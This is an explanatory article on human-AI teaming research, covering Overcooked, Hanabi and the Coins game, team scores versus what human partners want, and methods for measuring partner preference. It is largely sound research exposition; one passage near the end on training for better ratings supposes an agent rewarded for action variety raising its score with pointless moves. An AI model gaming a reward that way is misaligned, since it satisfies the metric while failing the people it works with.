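# What human teammates want from an AI partner besides a high score

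## What a team score measures and what human teammates also want

Human-AI teaming is the study of people who work toward a common goal with an AI agent or a robot that acts on its own. The partner may be a robot arm at an assembly bench or a computer-controlled player in a game. Researchers mostly judge such a team by its team score, a count of what the team achieves together, such as soups delivered or points collected. The person usually cares about the score, but also about how much of the work falls to them, whether they can choose their part of it, whether they can tell what the partner will do next, and whether their contribution makes a difference. A wish like these, which the person brings to the work but the score doesn't measure, is an implicit objective.

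### Two cooks and one score

Much of the research uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a restaurant together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version for experiments. Two cooks move around a small grid and carry three onions, one at a time, to a pot. The soup cooks for 20 time steps, then one of them fetches a plate, fills it and takes it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work, and they keep making soup until time runs out. The cooks cannot stand on the same square, according to the player instructions in *CooT* (2025), a later study with the same game, so one can easily block the other in a narrow kitchen.

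A person playing in such a kitchen with a fast agent might pick up an onion and find the pot full by the time they reach it. When they turn to get a plate, the agent is already coming the other way with one, so they step back to let it pass. The team finishes with ten soups and 200 points, a good result, but the agent delivered eight of the soups. The person spent the last part of the round mostly standing in a corner to stay out of the way.

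A team score doesn't measure how much the players worked together. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) show in *Who is Helping Whom?* that in many Overcooked kitchens, one player can finish the task while the other idles, and the team earns about as much reward as a pair that works closely together. The researchers counted useful hand-offs, in which one cook's action sets up the other's and the food ends up served. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other takes it to the pot. In the Counter Circuit layout, where passing onions over the counter saves a long walk, two different agents each earned 120 points when paired with a copy of themselves, but one pair made about ten useful hand-offs and the other made fewer than two.

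Biswas and colleagues also ran a study with 36 students, five of them in a pilot. In Counter Circuit, the students often started a hand-off, but the four agents tested failed to take up between 70% and 98% of these offers. Reward was strongly correlated with useful hand-offs in a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone (0.81), but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). So the same score can come from very different ways of working together. Hand-offs don't measure what people want, though, and some players may be happy with a pot to themselves.

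### How an agent learns to pursue the score

Agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts toward those that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. Carroll and colleagues at first gave their agents small extra rewards for steps such as putting an onion in a pot, then phased these out during training, leaving only the shared reward for deliveries. An eight-two split of ten soups earns the same reward as a five-five split, so training favors neither split unless it changes the total.

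The agent also needs a training partner, and in self-play that partner is a copy of itself. If J(A, B) is the average team score when policy A controls one cook and policy B the other, self-play searches for the policy with the highest J(A, A). Cross-play tests an agent with a partner it didn't train with, and measures J(A, B). The goal is zero-shot coordination, which means working well with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. A person playing with an agent for the first time is such a partner.

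*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy game to show why a high score in self-play is weak evidence that an agent will do well with a stranger. Two players, unable to talk, each pull one of ten levers. They earn points only if they pull the same one, and nine of the levers are worth 1 point while the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and scores a perfect 1 with its copy. Another agent, trained separately, has probably settled on a different lever, so together they get nothing. Strangers who each pick a 1-point lever at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but agents trained in self-play never learn to choose it.

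The same thing happens in the kitchen. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately by self-play. In Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with one another, although in the simplest kitchen the averages were almost the same (259 and 257). Much of the gap came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. When the agents practised from a wider range of starting situations, still only with copies of themselves, their average with one another in Counter Circuit rose to 140.

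Carroll and colleagues noticed that self-play agents in a ring-shaped kitchen tended to stick to one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. When a person came the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave up and moved. The researchers called these agents "headstrong", but their study with 60 human players nevertheless compared the agents by average reward.

Cross-play scores have since improved greatly. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had large language models write policies as program code and refine them with self-play alone. They tested these policies in OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game by Gessler and colleagues in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. On one layout, ordinary self-play agents had scored 195 with their copies and 40 with other agents. Policies written by the model GPT-6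 Astra scored 213 and 211. On most layouts, the gap between the two scores is now small. Some larger gaps remain, mostly where partners have to work out a convention during the game.

These scores come from programs paired with other programs, though, and an agent that scores just as well with an unfamiliar partner may still leave that partner with nothing to do. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) observe in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* that most AI benchmarks still emphasize what a system achieves in isolation over how it interacts with people.

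### Four implicit objectives

A fair workload is a division of the work that the person accepts as reasonable. Experimenters approximate it with simple, crude numbers. The contribution share is the fraction of the team score, or of the work, that the person produced. In the scene above, it is 20% if we count deliveries, but that leaves out other work. The cook who delivered two soups may have carried most of the onions for the other eight. The score inequality is the absolute difference between the person's score and the partner's, which is six soups here. It doesn't show which of them was ahead.

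A fair division of work also leaves the human enough to do. In *What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026), 24 people played a virtual-reality puzzle game with an AI companion that helped to different degrees. When the companion solved the whole puzzle, players reported the lowest workload, but also less autonomy and less enjoyment than in the other modes. This is an extreme case, since the player had nothing left to do, but it fits an older psychological theory that autonomy and competence make games enjoyable.

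Role autonomy is the person's freedom to choose which part of the work to do, and when. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen that accepts two soups, one made with three onions and the other with three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many more steps, but a player who dislikes onions starts making it anyway. The agent trained with a pool of partners that all pursued the score, so it has only ever needed to make onion soup. It ignores what the player is doing and adds onions to the pot, and the mixed soup earns nothing.

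Predictability is how well the person can tell in advance what the partner will do. Without it, a cook cannot decide whether to fetch a plate or leave it to the partner. Joint activity theory, an account of how people coordinate, treats the ability to anticipate each other as a condition of good teamwork. But an agent can be predictable without being helpful, for example by never moving.

Feeling useful is the sense that one's own contribution matters to the result, and it doesn't always match contribution share. Someone who delivers half the soups may not feel useful if they suspect the agent could have delivered them all alone. Passing onions through a hatch is a smaller share of the work, but it can feel useful to someone who knows that no soup could be made without them. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) treat this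 sense as a condition of teamwork. In their account, people feel part of a team only if they experience themselves as active members as well as seeing the AI contribute.

The agent is trained to treat the score as the team's whole goal, but the person cooking with it wants other things too. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) suggests that people may care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Sometimes the team would have to deliver fewer soups to give the person what they want, as when a player wants to do a task that the agent could do faster. But often there are many ways to reach the same score, and nothing in the agent's training favors the one its partner would like.

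### Asking people which partner they want

The most common method is a rating scale, on which players mark how far they agree with a statement about their partner after a round. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) used five-point scales for statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way." Attig and colleagues developed two six-point questionnaires and checked them on 409 people in three studies. One covers the partner's cooperative behaviour, and the other includes the respondent's own contribution. Ratings are detailed and easy to collect, but people with the same opinion may choose different numbers, and the answers depend heavily on the question. *CooT* asked players to rank seven agents "according to their performance", which practically told them to ignore anything else they wanted from a partner.

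A forced choice avoids the problem of differing scales. The person plays with two partners and then must name the better one, as in the experiments of Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*. The answer does not show how strong the preference is, and it has no consequences. Like a rating or a ranking, it is a stated preference, meaning what a person says about a partner.

A revealed preference is one that people show by choosing whom to work with, or whether to work with a partner at all. McDonald and Gonzalez let players try three kinds of partner and then choose one for a final round. They paid players a bonus for every dish, so anyone who chose a weaker partner could expect to earn less. That makes the choice more informative than a rating, though curiosity or a single lucky round can still influence it.

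To find out what drives such choices, Mayer and colleagues use a standard model of pairwise comparison, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each partner a utility, a single number for how attractive that partner is, and builds the number from measurable features. The odds of choosing A over B are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Their logarithm is a weighted sum of the differences between the two partners:

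log [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + w₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + …

A₁ and B₁ might be the team scores with each partner, and A₂ and B₂ the score inequalities. The analyst finds the weights that best predict which partners people chose. Mayer and colleagues add a constant to account for any general tendency to favour the partner who came first.

In an invented example, partner A is the fast agent from the kitchen. With A, the team makes ten soups, two by the person and eight by the agent, so the inequality is 6. With partner B, the team makes nine soups, four by the person and five by the agent, so the inequality is 1. Suppose each soup has a weight of 0.5 and each unit of inequality a weight of −0.2. A's extra soup adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the person chooses A, and its five extra units of inequality subtract 1.0. The log-odds are therefore −0.5, a probability of about 38%, so most people with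 these weights would choose B despite its lower score.

The ratio of the weights gives an exchange rate, the number of units of one good that people require to give up one unit of another. Here it is 0.5 divided by 0.2, so people would give up one soup to reduce inequality by 2.5 units. This figure depends on the model's assumption that the sixth unit of inequality bothers people exactly as much as the first. And if the more equal partner is also more polite, the weight on inequality will include the effect of politeness unless the analyst measures that as well.

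### Three claims to keep apart

One claim is that people prefer some partners to others even when the scores are equal. If B were replaced with a partner that also reaches ten soups, with each cook making five, only 23% would now choose A under the same weights. Choosing the new partner gives up no soups, so this preference could be just a tie-breaker, too weak to outweigh a single soup. An experiment can test the claim by matching the scores or by adjusting for them in the analysis.

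A stronger claim is that people choose a partner with a lower score, as in the original example. Testing this requires partners that differ in score and players who can notice the difference. Players who can't tell nine soups from ten aren't knowingly giving up a soup when they choose the lower-scoring partner.

Serving people's wishes may also raise the score. Suppose B keeps out of the way, and the person, no longer stuck in the corner, delivers five soups to B's six, so the team makes eleven. Only 18% would choose A, but we couldn't infer from this that the rest would give up soups for a considerate partner, because B is more considerate and also has the higher team score. To find out whether consideration raises the score, the experimenter has to compare team scores, not just ask people which partner they prefer. Experiments support some of these claims, but a headline such as "people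 prefer considerate partners" fits all three, even though they have very different consequences for a designer. If consideration raises the score, an agent that pursues the score with real people should learn some of it unprompted, but if consideration means fewer soups, somebody has to decide how many to give up.

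## Hanabi: equal scores, different verdicts on the partner

In 2021, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that people playing the card game Hanabi strongly preferred one AI partner to another, although they scored about as well with both. The partner they preferred followed rules that a programmer had written, and the one they disliked had learned the game by reinforcement learning. In 2025, the same group published a test of eight agents in which some of the best-liked partners had learned the game.

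### A game of hints

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. In the two-player game, each holds five cards from a 50-card deck with five colors and ranks from 1 to 5. Together they build one pile per color, playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each card added to a pile earns a point, so a perfect game scores 25.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the players regain a token by discarding a card or playing a 5. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and the third mistake ends the game. Some researchers then count the score as zero, while others let the team keep its points, so averages from different studies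 are not always comparable.

With so few hints, players try to get more from each one than its literal meaning. If both partners understand a color hint as "play this card", a player who learns that one of their cards is green can play it without knowing its rank. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish grounded information, which the rules guarantee, from a convention, which is a further meaning the partners share. A partner with a different convention might give the same hint to mean "keep this card", and then playing it could cost a life.

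### Twenty-nine players, two partners

The learned agent in the 2021 experiment was Other-Play, from the same paper as the game with ten levers. Hu and colleagues designed its training to prevent private codes. The colors in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the program relabels them at random before each training game, separately for each player. A code such as "a blue hint means discard your first card" stops working, because one player's blue may be the other's red. But some codes survive the relabeling. One of their agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which no newcomer would guess. They tested their best agent with 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

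The other partner, SmartBot, follows rules written by the programmer Arthur O'Dwyer, including some common human conventions. Both agents average 23 to 24 points when they play with copies of themselves.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, expected people to score higher with Other-Play than with SmartBot and to prefer it. Their 29 participants played a practice game and then three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. Roughly half played with SmartBot first. Participants rated the agent and the team after every game and compared the two agents directly at the end.

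The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). If the two agents were equally good partners, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that they were equal, because Hanabi scores depend heavily on the deck, which the researchers didn't match between the agents, and with 29 players they could have missed a modest difference.

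Participants favored SmartBot on all seven questions about the partners' merits, including which one they would rather play with, trusted more and understood more. They were evenly split only on mental workload, and the comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes seemed like little work because players had given up on it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, another found the rule-based SmartBot dumb but workable.

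Participants also judged SmartBot to be the better Hanabi player, so many may not have felt they had to choose between a good score and a partner they liked.

Three players are harder to explain that way. Each reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave the strongest possible answer in favor of SmartBot. They seem to have preferred the lower-scoring partner, but they were three of 29 players, and their answers didn't commit them to anything.

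The ten less experienced players rated the two agents about equally, while the 19 experienced ones rated Other-Play far lower than the novices did. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations and lose this advantage when a partner has strange habits. If so, the problem would matter at work, where specialists are likely to be the first users of such systems.

However, the experiment compared only one learned agent, Other-Play, with one rule-based agent, SmartBot, which had the advantage of using conventions many people already knew. The players may have disliked Other-Play's particular habits rather than anything common to learned agents.

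### Eight partners, 241 players

The laboratory's researchers next developed Any-Play, an agent that trains with partners of deliberately varied styles and has to work out which style it is facing. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they thought an agent's score with agents trained by other methods was the best available predictor of how it would do with people. It was still unclear whether that score also predicted what people would like.

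Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested this with 241 participants and eight agents. Three agents were rule-based: SmartBot, the weaker HolmesBot, and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The five learned agents were Other-Play, Any-Play and three versions of Off-Belief, whose training limits how much it infers from a partner's moves. The agents first played with one another, 125 games per pairing, so that the researchers could measure their behavior without human players.

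Each participant then played four games with one agent and four with another, both drawn at random. The first game with each was for practice. Participants were paid $5 plus a dollar for every point of their average score. After each set of games, they rated their agreement with eight statements, and the researchers summed six of the answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. Two of the six were about whether player and agent understood each other's intentions, and the others were about teamwork, trust, predictability and how well the team would do in a future game. (The newer questionnaires by Attig and colleagues measure similar things, and 94 Hanabi players took part in checking them.) During play, participants could also click a button labeled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable".

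The team score correlated only weakly with the rating (r = 0.35), accounting for about 12% of the variation in ratings (r²). Much of that comes from RandomBot, which plays terribly and received the lowest ratings. Without it, r falls to 0.20 and the share to 4%.

Participants rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally this time, whereas those in 2021 had strongly preferred one over the other. Siu and colleagues recruited through a university's subject pool and mailing lists, so their sample may have included fewer experienced players, and the novices in 2021 had also rated the two agents alike. People may also notice a difference more easily when they compare the agents directly than when they rate them separately, and with agents drawn at random from eight, only about nine of the 241 participants would have met both.

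### What went with a good rating

The researchers compared the team score with several measures of the agents' behavior. Action entropy measures how varied an agent's moves are. If p(a) is the fraction of turns on which the agent makes move a, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The two-player game has 20 possible moves: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting any of five colors or five ranks. An agent that always discards its first card has an entropy of 0, while one that makes all 20 moves equally often has an entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0.

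Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. It is close to zero if the two moves are unrelated, and high if particular hints reliably lead to particular responses.

A dominated move is one that is plainly worse than another available move. Siu and colleagues counted two kinds: discarding a card known to fit and playing a card known not to fit. They also counted how often an agent made the obviously good move of playing a card known to fit.

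The correlations with the teamwork rating come from *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. An asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Measure | r, all eight agents | r, without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Team score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with copies of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05* |
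| Action entropy | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to fit | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to fit | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Playing a card known not to fit | 0.33 | 0.06* |

Excluding RandomBot, agents' scores with other kinds of agent barely predicted people's ratings, although the laboratory had hoped they would. Other-Play and Any-Play had the best such scores, averaging about 16 points with unfamiliar agents, but people rated both low.

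Players understandably gave lower ratings to agents that more often discarded a card known to fit, since they spend a token to tell the agent about a useful card and then see it thrown away. Without RandomBot, each additional percentage point of such discards went with a drop of 9 points in the 35-point rating. But none of those seven agents made this move more than 0.5% of the time, so the 9-point figure is an extrapolation. Across the range they covered, the fitted drop is about 4.5 points. The line can't continue much further, because at RandomBot's rate of 4.1% it would predict a loss of 37 points, more than the whole scale. With RandomBot in the analysis, the drop is only 2.5 points per percentage point.

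The button clicks are separate evidence that people notice such moves. Of the clicks after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card known not to fit. Of the clicks after a discard, 13% were for a card known to fit. When the agents play one another, each mistake makes up around 1% of moves or less. Still, most of the moves that players found questionable were neither of these mistakes.

### Learned partners that people liked

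The Off-Belief agents were among the highest rated of the eight. Like Other-Play, they were trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning itself can't explain the low ratings of 2021. One of the three Off-Belief versions scored about 24 points when paired with a copy of itself, the highest such score of all eight agents.

The agents differ mainly in how they learn to interpret a partner's past moves. Hu and colleagues train the level-1 agent as if every past move had been random. When a random partner hints "green", the hint still identifies a green card but gives no reason to believe that the card can be played. The agent therefore relies on the literal content of hints. It assumes that its partner's future moves will follow its own strategy, so it also learns to give hints whose literal content is useful.

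A small game illustrates the idea. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet for himself. Agents trained by self-play develop a code in which the light stands for one of the animals. They earn 10 points with the roughly half of partners that use the same code and lose 10 with the others. The level-1 agents learn to remove the barrier, so any two of them earn 5 points together.

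In Hanabi this makes the agent's plays easy to follow, because a person can check them against facts that both players know. The level-1 agent knows both the color and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. For another 28% it knows only the rank, but the card can be played whatever its color. A person who wants such a partner to play a card can tell it what the card is, without learning a code first.

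A level-2 agent interprets its partner's past moves as those of a level-1 agent, which tends to share useful facts. Each higher level likewise interprets its partner's moves as those of an agent one level below. By level 4, the agent often plays cards it has only partial information about.

These agents also do better than Other-Play with partners that imitate humans. Hu and colleagues paired them with a program trained to imitate human players, and the level-4 agent averaged 16.76 points to Other-Play's 8.55. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stronger imitations from more than 100,000 two-player games. With these partners, the level-4 agent averaged 21.04 points and Other-Play 13.91, but their medians were closer, at 22 and 19. Other-Play's average is far below its median, which suggests that it often did quite well with these partners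 but sometimes lost the game outright and scored zero.

### Literal or familiar?

Experienced human players rely on more than the literal meaning of each other's hints, so we should not conclude that people simply like partners who mean exactly what they say. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured this by calculating how likely each played card was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. If the literal information implies that 40% of a set of plays will fail, and only 5% do, the convention gap is 35 percentage points. Such a gap can arise when a partner's choice of hint conveys more than its literal content.

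The gap was 1.6 points for level-1 Off-Belief agents and rose steadily to 21.7 at level 5. Human pairs had a gap of 26.2, larger than any agent's. The humans played on a website whose community teaches a system of conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less.

The higher-level agents seem to have arrived at some of the same conventions as these players. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that the level-5 agent's most common kind of play is a card that its partner has just identified by color. Going by the hint's literal meaning alone, such a play should fail 41% of the time, but it fails less than 1% of the time. The gap is 40.3 points, compared with 40.9 for people in the same situation. Both evidently treat a color hint as an invitation to play. Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play consistently settles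 on rank hints for this purpose, and their Other-Play agents scored only about 4 points with an agent that used color hints. An experienced player who hinted a color and watched Other-Play discard the card may have run into this mismatch, though the 2021 data aren't enough to confirm it.

Off-Belief agents may be easy to understand partly because their conventions are familiar, but they don't share all of people's conventions. Experienced people sometimes use a technique called the finesse, hinting at one card to get the partner to play another, and Off-Belief agents almost never respond by playing the other card. When people play an unhinted card immediately after a color hint about a different one, they fail less than 6% of the time, even though the chance of failure based only on the hint's literal information is about 70%.

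A strictly literal partner could even mislead people. Fukushima and colleagues also analyzed some 2,000 games from a 2017 experiment in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of these chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, while the third, called Outer, just gave informative hints. Going only by the literal information they had, people played cards with a 38% to 41% chance of failing with all three agents. With Outer, 34% of these plays failed, compared with only 14% with one of the intention-based agents. People apparently looked for a purpose behind all three agents' hints, and with Outer they often inferred one that wasn't there. Two of the 228 participants supplied over half of the plays, but the difference from Outer also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents. The researchers had no ratings to show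 which agent people liked.

### What eight agents can tell us

The 241 participants in the 2025 experiment gave 482 ratings, but each measure of an agent's behavior has only one value per agent. Without RandomBot, each measure has seven values, three of them from closely related Off-Belief agents. The significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is, because hundreds of ratings of the same seven agents are weak evidence of how people would rate an eighth. Anything that sets the well-liked Off-Belief agents apart from the others will correlate with the ratings, whether or not people care about it.

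Action entropy is hard to interpret. The three Off-Belief agents have values between 2.76 and 2.82, and every other agent except RandomBot is below 2.75. People may like the variety, or something else about these agents that happens to go with it. Instantaneous coordination is even harder to interpret. Its correlation comes from a curved fit, which can follow a handful of points more closely than a straight line. RandomBot, the lowest rated, has a value of 0.02, and the Off-Belief agents lie between 0.16 and 0.33. But Any-Play, which people also rated low, has 0.44, so more coordination of this kind is evidently not always better.

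The comparison with the team score is also somewhat uneven, because a person's score with an agent comes from three games and depends heavily on luck with the deck and the person's own skill. An agent's average over many games with other agents avoids most of this noise, which may be one reason it sometimes predicts the ratings better. People also rate the same partner differently, so no single number for the agent could predict their ratings perfectly.

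The result for action entropy is compatible with people wanting a predictable partner, because entropy measures variety over whole games, while predictability depends on what the agent does in a given situation. An agent that always plays a card as soon as it knows the card fits, and otherwise gives a hint or discards by fixed rules, will make many different moves as the situation changes, but a partner who knows the rules can foresee them all. One of the six statements in the teamwork rating was about predictability, so agents with varied moves may well have earned some of their points by being predictable.

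Siu and colleagues suspect that people like varied, exploratory play in Hanabi but expect the opposite in some other tasks, such as manufacturing, where a partner that repeats the same action may be ideal. McDonald and Gonzalez found that people preferred predictable settings in Overcooked.

### Training for a better rating

Siu and colleagues propose that developers reward agents for more than the team score during training. A simple version would be

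reward = team score + w₁ × action entropy + w₂ × coordination − w₃ × dominated moves

with the correlations as a guide to the weights. They doubt, however, that a single formula could work for human-AI teams in general. Hanabi restricts communication so tightly that links between behavior and preference should be easier to find there than in most tasks, and even so no measure predicted the ratings strongly. They expect the score and the penalty for dominated moves to carry over to other tasks better than entropy or coordination.

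A correlation across existing agents also doesn't show what would happen if an agent were trained to score higher on a measure. RandomBot has the highest action entropy of the eight agents and the lowest rating. An agent rewarded for variety could raise its entropy with pointless moves. Because a good response to a hint depends on the cards, rewarding coordination directly could encourage the kind of rigid private code that Other-Play was meant to prevent.

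Penalizing dominated moves seems safer because these moves are bad in themselves. But the learned agents already rarely discard cards known to fit (0.2% of cases or fewer), so penalizing those discards would barely change the agents. Penalizing plays of cards known not to fit is more promising. Other-Play and Any-Play made such plays more often than the other agents, and the button clicks show that people notice, although the correlation with the ratings was close to zero.

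Ross Allen, a co-author of both studies, has suggested that the agent could explain its moves instead of changing them. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the 2021 experiment, he predicts that if a player could ask after the game why the agent made an odd move, a good answer would restore trust even if the agent played exactly as before. That would help when a sound move looks strange, but a player whose useful card has just been discarded may want a different move next time, however good the explanation.

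## The Coins game and the measurement of partner preference

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) let people reject an AI partner, whereas the Hanabi players could only say which partner they preferred. After a game with an agent, participants chose whether to play the next one with the same agent or alone. Evolutionary biologists and behavioral economists already used this method, called partner choice, but experiments with AI partners had relied on asking people for their opinions.

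### Whose coin is it?

In Coins, two players of different colors move around a small room. Coins appear at random, each in one of the two players' colors. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's color also takes 2 points from that player. Grabbing every coin within reach always earns a player more in the short run, but the pair does best if each takes only their own color. Two players who grab everything have a combined score near zero, because half the coins add 1 point to it and the other half subtract 1.

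Unlike Overcooked and Hanabi, Coins has no team score. Each player has a separate score, and the players' interests partly conflict.

McKee and colleagues trained their agents by self-play, but changed what counted as a reward:

reward = own points × cos θ + other player's points × sin θ

At θ = 0°, the agent is selfish and learns only from its own points. At 45°, it is prosocial and gives both players' points the same weight, about 0.71. Taking a coin of the other player's color is worth 1 to the selfish agent and 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71 to the prosocial one. In training, the selfish agents learned to take coins of both colors, while the prosocial agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone. To vary skill as well, the researchers made an erratic version of each agent by replacing its moves with random ones half the time.

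The three studies involved 501 people recruited online. In Study 1, 101 people each played 12 one-minute games, arranged so that they compared each of the four agents with the other three. Participants earned 10 cents a point. After each game, they rated the other player on five-point scales as "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent". The first two ratings make up a measure of warmth and the last two a measure of competence. Social psychologists use these dimensions to describe first impressions of whether someone means well and whether they can do what they intend. After every second game, participants said which of the last two partners they preferred.

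Another 99 people did the same in Study 2, with 2 points added to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In Study 3, 301 people played this version with a single agent, rated it, and then decided whether to play with it again.

In Study 1, people rated the prosocial agents warmer than the selfish ones, with averages of 2.52 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap in competence was much smaller, with averages of 2.53 for the steady agents and 2.00 for the erratic ones, so competence had less chance to affect people's preferences.

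### Warmth predicted more than score

McKee and colleagues tested how well they could predict preferences from the participant's own score, from the ratings of warmth and competence, and from all three together.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of preference | rating | rating | play again or alone |
| R², score only | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| R², warmth and competence only | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
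| Odds ratio for warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Odds ratio for score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | not significant |

R² is roughly the share of variation explained. The researchers calculated it differently in Study 3, so the Study 3 values are comparable only with each other. The odds ratios come from the model with all three predictors, and each gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in one predictor. In Study 3, someone with an even chance of playing again would have a 69% chance if they had found the partner one standard deviation warmer, with the same score and the same impression of its competence.

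Warmth was the best predictor of partner preference in all three studies, including the one in which people had to act on their preference. Competence counted slightly against a partner in the first two studies, which the researchers hadn't expected. (In the main text, competence also remains significant beside score in Study 3, but the detailed results give p = 0.44.) This may be because a selfish partner who plays well takes more of your coins. Participants preferred the erratic selfish agent to the steady one. People should value skill more in a game with a shared score.

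Warmth may predict partner preference better than score partly because participants had to guess their scores. The screen showed the three most recent pickups but no running total. Their scores also depended on luck and their own speed, whereas they could easily notice a partner taking their coins. The new rules in Study 2 made score an even poorer guide to a partner's behavior, because they added 2 points to a player's score for every coin that either player picked up, however considerately the partner behaved.

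The ratings also don't show that warmth caused the preference, since people may call a partner warm because they already like it. The agents' training is better evidence because the researchers controlled it, and participants clearly preferred the prosocial agents. But these agents also left people's coins alone, so we can't separate participants' liking for a considerate partner from their liking for the points they gained from its behavior.

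Some participants seemed to care about more than their own points. They said they felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents, and one wrote that a partner's niceness "made me feel bad".

### What a refusal adds

People comparing two partners usually prefer one, even if they would rather have neither. Giving them the option of playing alone reveals whether they would. Their choice also determines how they spend the next game and what they earn, so they can lose out by giving the answer the experimenter seems to want. It resembles the decision people make outside the laboratory about whether to use an AI system at all.

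McKee and colleagues found similar patterns in ratings and choices, and concluded that what people say about agents is more than empty talk. But different people took part in each study, so the results don't show that individuals act on what they say.

A yes-or-no choice doesn't show why participants chose as they did, and they had known their partner for only one minute. They could also refuse a partner they liked because they expected to earn more alone. Someone playing alone gets 3 points for each coin and has no competition, while someone with a partner gains 2 points whenever the partner picks up a coin of its own color. Which option earns more points depends on how fast the person collects coins. Refusing a partner therefore didn't clearly mean giving up points, and we can't infer from the study how many points people would give up for a warmer partner.

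Many tasks also have no solo version. Nobody can play Hanabi alone, and a worker may not be free to work without the robot. Experimenters can then let people choose between partners, as McDonald and Gonzalez did, but that choice doesn't show whether people want a partner at all.

### Questionnaires on workload and fluency

Researchers can't tell from a choice alone why someone made it, so they still need questionnaires. A common one for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers combine the six ratings into one number, sometimes weighting them by how much each mattered to the person.

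The NASA-TLX can show that a partner leaves someone with too much to do, but a low workload is not necessarily good, as the virtual-reality puzzle game showed. It also doesn't ask whether the division of work was fair or whether the person chose their part. Frustration might come from either problem, but it could just as well come from a difficult task.

The roboticist Guy Hoffman compiled questionnaire items on fluency, the sense that two partners' actions fit together smoothly. For example, people rate how much they agree that the human-robot team worked fluently together. Other items ask about trust in the robot and which partner contributed more. Hoffman also proposed measures based only on timing, such as how long each partner is idle and how much of the time both work at once.

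Measuring idle time would reveal the cook stuck in the corner, and the items on who carried the team come close to measuring contribution share. But a team can work fluently while the person does a job they don't want.

### Two new scales for cooperation

The scales by Attig and colleagues are more specific to working with AI. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale, based on joint activity theory, has 14 statements about the partner. They begin with "I had the feeling that" and end with phrases such as "the agent kept me informed about its actions" or "it was predictable how the agent would react in different situations". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements in three groups: the team ("The agent and I were a team"), the partner ("The agent supported me") and the self ("I contributed to achieving the common goal").

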